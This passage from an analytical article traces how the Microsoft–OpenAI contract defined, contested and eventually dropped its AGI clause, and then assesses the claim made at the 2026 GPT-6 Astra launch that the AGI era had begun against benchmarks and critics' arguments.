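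Secrecy is the more serious problem. OpenAI kept giving the public the charter definition after its largest investor had negotiated a further condition. Neither company was obliged to publish the contract, but outsiders trying to work out the consequences of an AGI declaration had an incomplete definition.

### Who gained from an early or a late declaration

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft's exclusive rights limited what OpenAI could sell through other cloud companies. The power to declare AGI was valuable in negotiations even if OpenAI never used it. An early declaration would also have been risky, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power and might have faced a long dispute over whether the claim was true.

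Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration of AGI, or from none. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from its relationship with OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft was reportedly barred from developing its own AGI until 2030. If AGI had been declared before then, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's most capable models while its contract still stopped it from building a replacement.

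The two chief executives' views of the technology matched these interests, though both men may have been sincere. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's consent, which Microsoft withheld while it tried to remove the clause. The Decoder reported that during the dispute Sam Altman suggested AGI was in sight, while Nadella dismissed "AGI hype" and called self-awarded AGI milestones nonsensical "benchmark hacking".

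Nadella proposed his own test for AGI: the world economy growing by 10% a year. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 at its recent pace of roughly 3%. Nobody could pass this test by training a model to do well in exams. But it measures how widely AI is used as well as what it can do, so slow regulators or a shortage of electricity could delay AGI by decades under this definition. Morris and colleagues had objected to economic definitions for this reason, and their objection applies much more to Nadella's test than to the charter. The test would also have delayed any declaration of AGI for a long time, which suited Microsoft. There is no sign that it was ever part of the contract.

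The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence, which would clearly have raised the threshold, and for commercial reasons.

### The expert panel, October 2025

Under the settlement the companies reached on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would point to one high-performing model and declare AGI prematurely.

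The settlement also reduced what Microsoft would lose if AGI were declared. According to the joint announcement published by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that rights to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would lapse at the same time, but the announcement lists weights among the things Microsoft would keep. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

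The panel was a real improvement on the charter, which had never provided for an outside judge. But the companies did not say who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* complained. The Decoder called AGI a bargaining chip between two technology giants and found it ironic that both chief executives had belittled the term and still made billions of dollars depend on it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* said the deal followed "months of AI developers shifting goalposts". The panel could have stopped OpenAI from lowering the bar on its own, but without published criteria, outsiders could not have told whether the two companies had moved it together.

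On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition, so readers could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the profit test or both.

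### The end of the clause, April 2026

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company.

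The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that no contractual trigger remains.

Microsoft no longer had to fear a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI could sell elsewhere without having to prove that it had built AGI. The Information reported that payments were capped at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a 20% share of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion.

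### If OpenAI had declared AGI in September 2026

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed the AGI threshold. The table shows what would have happened under each version of the contract if that version had still been in force, OpenAI had made its claim as a formal declaration, and the declaration had been accepted.

| Version | Who would decide | Test | Effect on Microsoft |
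|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The charter's wording, applied to a single system | Keeps its licence to earlier models but has no rights to Astra or its successors |
| 2023, as reported | The board, using a method approved by Microsoft | The charter's wording, plus the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors | Loses its exclusive rights |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI declares; an expert panel verifies | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | Loses exclusivity, revenue share and research methods; keeps models and products until 2032, including Astra |
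| April 2026 | Nobody | None | None |

Shane Legg doubted that Astra met OpenAI's definition. Under the 2019 terms, the board could have ignored him. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft could have refused to approve a method that let Astra pass. Under the 2025 terms, the panel could have agreed with Legg, in which case nothing would have changed.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI earned $200 billion between the declaration and the end of 2030. Microsoft's 20% share would be $40 billion. Under the October 2025 agreement, a verified declaration would have spared OpenAI all of it. Under the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI would owe up to the reported $38 billion cap, less whatever it had already paid towards it, with or without AGI. OpenAI's claim in September therefore had no effect on what it owed Microsoft, so a wish to escape the contract cannot explain why OpenAI made it.

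### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had tried to use the clause in court two and a half years earlier. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in San Francisco that February, alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside the licence Microsoft had obtained in 2020. Musk cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier test. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI.

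The claim was weak under the contract's wording. The researchers had called GPT-4 a "still incomplete" version of AGI, and passing exams does not make a system highly autonomous or show that it outperforms people at most paid work. Elsewhere the complaint described AGI more loosely, as a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. Musk's case that OpenAI had betrayed its mission depended on a low bar for AGI.

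Musk had a better argument about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and most of its members then left. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new directors with Microsoft's approval, and that they lacked the expertise and independence to make the AGI decision. Messages later disclosed in the case partly support him. Nadella objected to two possible directors, and someone he suggested later joined the board, GeekWire reported. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Even so, Microsoft had been consulted about who should sit on a board that could cut off its access to new OpenAI technology.

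The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought it "wild" that a trial might require a jury to define AGI. In the end, no jury had to. Musk dropped the San Francisco suit and sued again in federal court later in 2024, and the claims that went to the jury in 2026 were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, according to Fortune (2026), and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that they never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 had ever been AGI under the contract.

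## From "we know how to build AGI" to the "AGI era": OpenAI's statements, 2023 to 2026

Like Musk, Sam Altman suggested that GPT-4 could pass for AGI, saying in 2023 that people would have taken it for AGI if they had seen it ten years earlier. He meant that expectations rise with the technology, and did not claim that OpenAI had reached its goal. Over the next three years, though, he said at various times that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, that the AGI milestone might already have passed, and that the term was useless. These remarks did not change the charter or the contract, but they matter because most investors and customers learn about AGI from interviews and headlines.

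### Altman's statements, 2024 to 2026

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and would "matter much less". He said the world would mostly go on as before and that many of the dangers OpenAI had warned about would come later, between AGI and superintelligence. The journalist Alex Heath saw this as an attempt to lower expectations, since OpenAI had said less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Heath had a point, because machines that outperformed people at most paid work, as OpenAI's charter defines AGI, would upend the labour market unless employers were very slow to use them. Altman was either assuming slow adoption or describing something weaker than the charter's AGI.

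Altman's statements in January 2025 were mixed. In a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January, he said AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that some people would call each of OpenAI's five tiers AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He also offered a rough test, AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do, and said he expected AGI during Donald Trump's term. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, took the interview as an admission that he had moved the goalposts. In a blog post at about the same time, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He never said what that traditional understanding was, as The Enlightened Spectator pointed out in *Artificial General Intelligence*. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that two weeks later he was trying to calm rumours on X that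 OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI.

In August 2025, when CNBC asked about AGI and OpenAI's new GPT-5 model, Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) called this retreat from the term striking, because talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars. Microsoft was then pushing to remove the AGI clause from its contract with OpenAI. Fortune also cited a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. If that report is right, the contract had begun to affect what OpenAI was willing to publish about measurement, which is more troubling than a change of tone in interviews.

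In December 2025 Altman suggested on Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast that AGI might have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported. He wanted people to agree on a definition of superintelligence instead. He proposed defining it as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as US president or as head of a major company or large scientific laboratory. This standard is much higher and clearer than the charter's definition of AGI.

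Early in 2026 Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to foresee. In August he told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

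Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. He also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring AGI would have no significance, according to Information Age.

Altman has consistently said that AGI has no sharp boundary, but he has been much less consistent about whether it has already arrived. In December 2025 he said it may have gone by, a few months later he said it needed further breakthroughs, and in August 2026 he said it was due by the end of the year. It is hard to find one definition of AGI that fits all three statements.

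### The Astra briefing

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, Greg Brockman said AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable" to feel the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified and added "I think we're there". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

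Many people had therefore mistaken the personal opinion of OpenAI's president, Brockman, for a company declaration. Horne (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises "a new generation of intelligence" but does not claim that the model is AGI. Still, Brockman was speaking at OpenAI's own event, and he must have known which sentence would make the headlines. OpenAI got the publicity without having to defend the claim. Siegler found this flippant, and thought OpenAI was a large part of the reason the term had become so loaded.

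Journalists at the same briefing used different definitions of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) gave the charter's wording. The Next Web gave the one that is easier to meet, systems "generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work, which is stricter than the charter's "most". Brockman left the verdict to the reader, which also left open the choice of definition.

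Brockman had a reason for seeing Astra as different. Techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* reports that during Musk's lawsuit he put progress towards AGI at 80% and said that models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". Astra can operate a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, so it can use programs that have no special connection for AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called this ability almost a "universal connector". On this view, Brockman did not simply change his mind, because Astra supplied much of the missing connection, although only to work that people do on computers.

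### Testing Astra against the charter

Whether Astra meets the charter's first condition, that AGI be "highly autonomous", depends on how much supervision the phrase allows. Astra can work through long tasks in ordinary software, and it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, at roughly 40 minutes per task. But OpenAI designed it to wait for the user's input on consequential decisions, and its safety checks can pause a task until somebody reviews it.

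The charter's next condition is that AI outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in 2025, comes fairly close to measuring this. Professionals from 44 occupations compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The launch tables for Astra leave GDPval out. This doesn't show that Astra did badly, since earlier OpenAI models had already matched or beaten the experts in most comparisons and the company may have thought the test had little left to measure. The omission is still odd, because OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era that same day. But even a perfect score would have shown only that Astra could do self-contained computer tasks with clear instructions, and a job involves more than that.

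Astra's published scores are high but uneven. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, compared with Astra's 61.2, so if general ability of this kind made Astra AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 would qualify too.

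The score that drew most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup. Its best score with the standard setup was 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Forlini's figure of 66% matches a post by François Chollet, who helped to create the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the discrepancy and treats the foundation's published table as the primary record, so 62.7% is the better figure.

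The two setups differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The gap is even wider at equal reasoning effort. At the setting that produced 99.9% in OpenAI's setup, Astra scored 54.8% under the standard one. The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while OpenAI's shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it.

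ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had tested without selecting for skill at puzzles. With OpenAI's setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, and called the result a material milestone.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call it that. The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so this was not a case of sceptics raising the standard after a success. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games under standard conditions, which Astra did not do. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had scores above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The games test how efficiently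 a system learns something new, not whether it can do a job, so high scores are little evidence that a system meets the charter's definition.

The Remote Labor Index is a more relevant test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In a table that Anthropic published in November 2026 with the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, Astra scores about 21% and Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its own Claude Opus 5.5 also scores about 21% in that table.

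That is very fast progress, but Astra still fell short of the professional on almost four projects in five, and every project was work done at a computer. This is the strongest evidence that Astra did not meet the charter definition in September, but it isn't conclusive, because freelance projects are not a representative sample of paid work. The index also doesn't count speed or price, so an AI that does slightly worse work for a hundredth of the cost still fails.

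In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a trial of six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one Brockman had presented, averaged 65% when graded against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't make a model a competent research employee. It can't show how the models compare with workers in general, many of whom would also fail to meet a research group's standard.

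Astra comes closer to meeting OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans". Its mathematics scores support this, and it also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart. The best previous limit was 240, and few people could contribute to such a result. Brockman's opinion is therefore defensible under this definition, though probably wrong under the first.

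### The accusations

Some critics think OpenAI weakened its standard for AGI until it could claim to have met it. This is largely true of how its leaders talk. An AGI that leaves the world mostly unchanged, or whose arrival is a matter of personal feeling, is a lesser achievement than the one OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a rival build. But the company never changed its charter definition to make it easier to meet, even though its leaders stopped applying it.

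OpenAI has also been accused of dropping the term AGI when it was inconvenient and bringing it back to please investors. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term. But he told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to go public in the US. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which is a major OpenAI partner, also announced that AGI had arrived with Astra.

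The timing fits this accusation fairly well. Altman played the term down in August 2025, when the Microsoft contract made it a source of conflict, and Brockman embraced it a year later, when the contract no longer mattered and a share sale was approaching. But while the clause was still in force, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. He also called the term irrelevant just before the Astra launch, which would be odd if OpenAI were planning to revive it. OpenAI had a financial interest in the claim, but nobody has shown that this was why Brockman made it.

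Walsh also doubted the claim itself. He said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. They may well find some, which would count against Astra being AGI under Demis Hassabis's definition. It would not count against it under the charter's, since a machine could fail at some tasks a child can do and still outperform adults at most paid work.

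Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, thinks the problem starts with the definitions. In her view, what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter favours productivity over qualities such as care and ethical judgement. The phrase "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools. She argues that without a stable definition, no benchmark score can establish that a system has entered a different category of intelligence.

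If OpenAI's definition of AGI is too vague to measure, as Johnson objects, it is hard to show that OpenAI lowered its standard. Both criticisms can be right only if the vagueness allowed OpenAI to lower the standard, which seems plausible. Johnson may also overstate the problem. The charter's wording is loose, but a system that falls short of professionals on most remote freelance projects clearly doesn't meet the definition.

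Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued that no capability threshold will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. Employers and governments therefore have no reason to act differently when a company announces AGI. If they are right, Altman was correct that a declaration has no significance, and Brockman had no good reason to make one, even informally.

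### What OpenAI and its defenders reply

Brockman's main reply is that progress turned out to be gradual. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". This argument predates Astra, since OpenAI had already described AGI as a point on a continuum in 2023. But an era needs a beginning, so gradual progress makes phrases like "the AGI era" harder to justify.

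Altman gave the same reply at a Semafor event in November 2026, when the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better versions of itself. He answered that, as with AGI, nobody could draw a clear line and say that it had not existed before and now suddenly did. The Chinese financial site JRJ reported that people then shared a clip of this online as his announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. But he had gone on to say that OpenAI's models were helping to develop their successors but were "absolutely not" improving themselves without human supervision. The misreading was unfair to Altman, though his three years of contradictory remarks made it easy to believe.

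Brockman also pointed out that people have their own definitions of AGI. That explains why they would disagree about Astra, but not why OpenAI left readers to decide whether Astra was AGI when it had published its own definition. OpenAI could have acknowledged that others define the term differently and still reported how Astra measured up to its own definition.

Defenders of the AI companies can use the AI effect to argue that sceptics are the ones who move the goalposts. Altman's remark about GPT-4 is a version of this argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the full case in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. The leading chatbots could handle even tasks their makers had not trained them for, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, an early computer that was slow and hard to use but already general-purpose. In their view, people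 resisted the conclusion that AGI had arrived partly because they distrusted the measurements and partly because they believed humans were special or feared the economic consequences.

This is partly true. Few people who dismiss today's models would have predicted in 2015 that a machine could do research mathematics and still not count as intelligent. But some sceptics set their tests in advance. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would pass no more than two of his five tests, which included writing long programs without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. AI may soon pass some of them, and if Marcus then asked for more, it would be fair to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

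The AI effect is a weaker defence for OpenAI than for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. OpenAI itself wrote "most economically valuable work" in 2018, so anyone who holds Astra to it is using the company's own standard, not one that sceptics devised after seeing what Astra could do. The 2023 argument doesn't support Brockman's timing either, because if being able to attempt almost any task is enough, the AGI era began several years before Astra.
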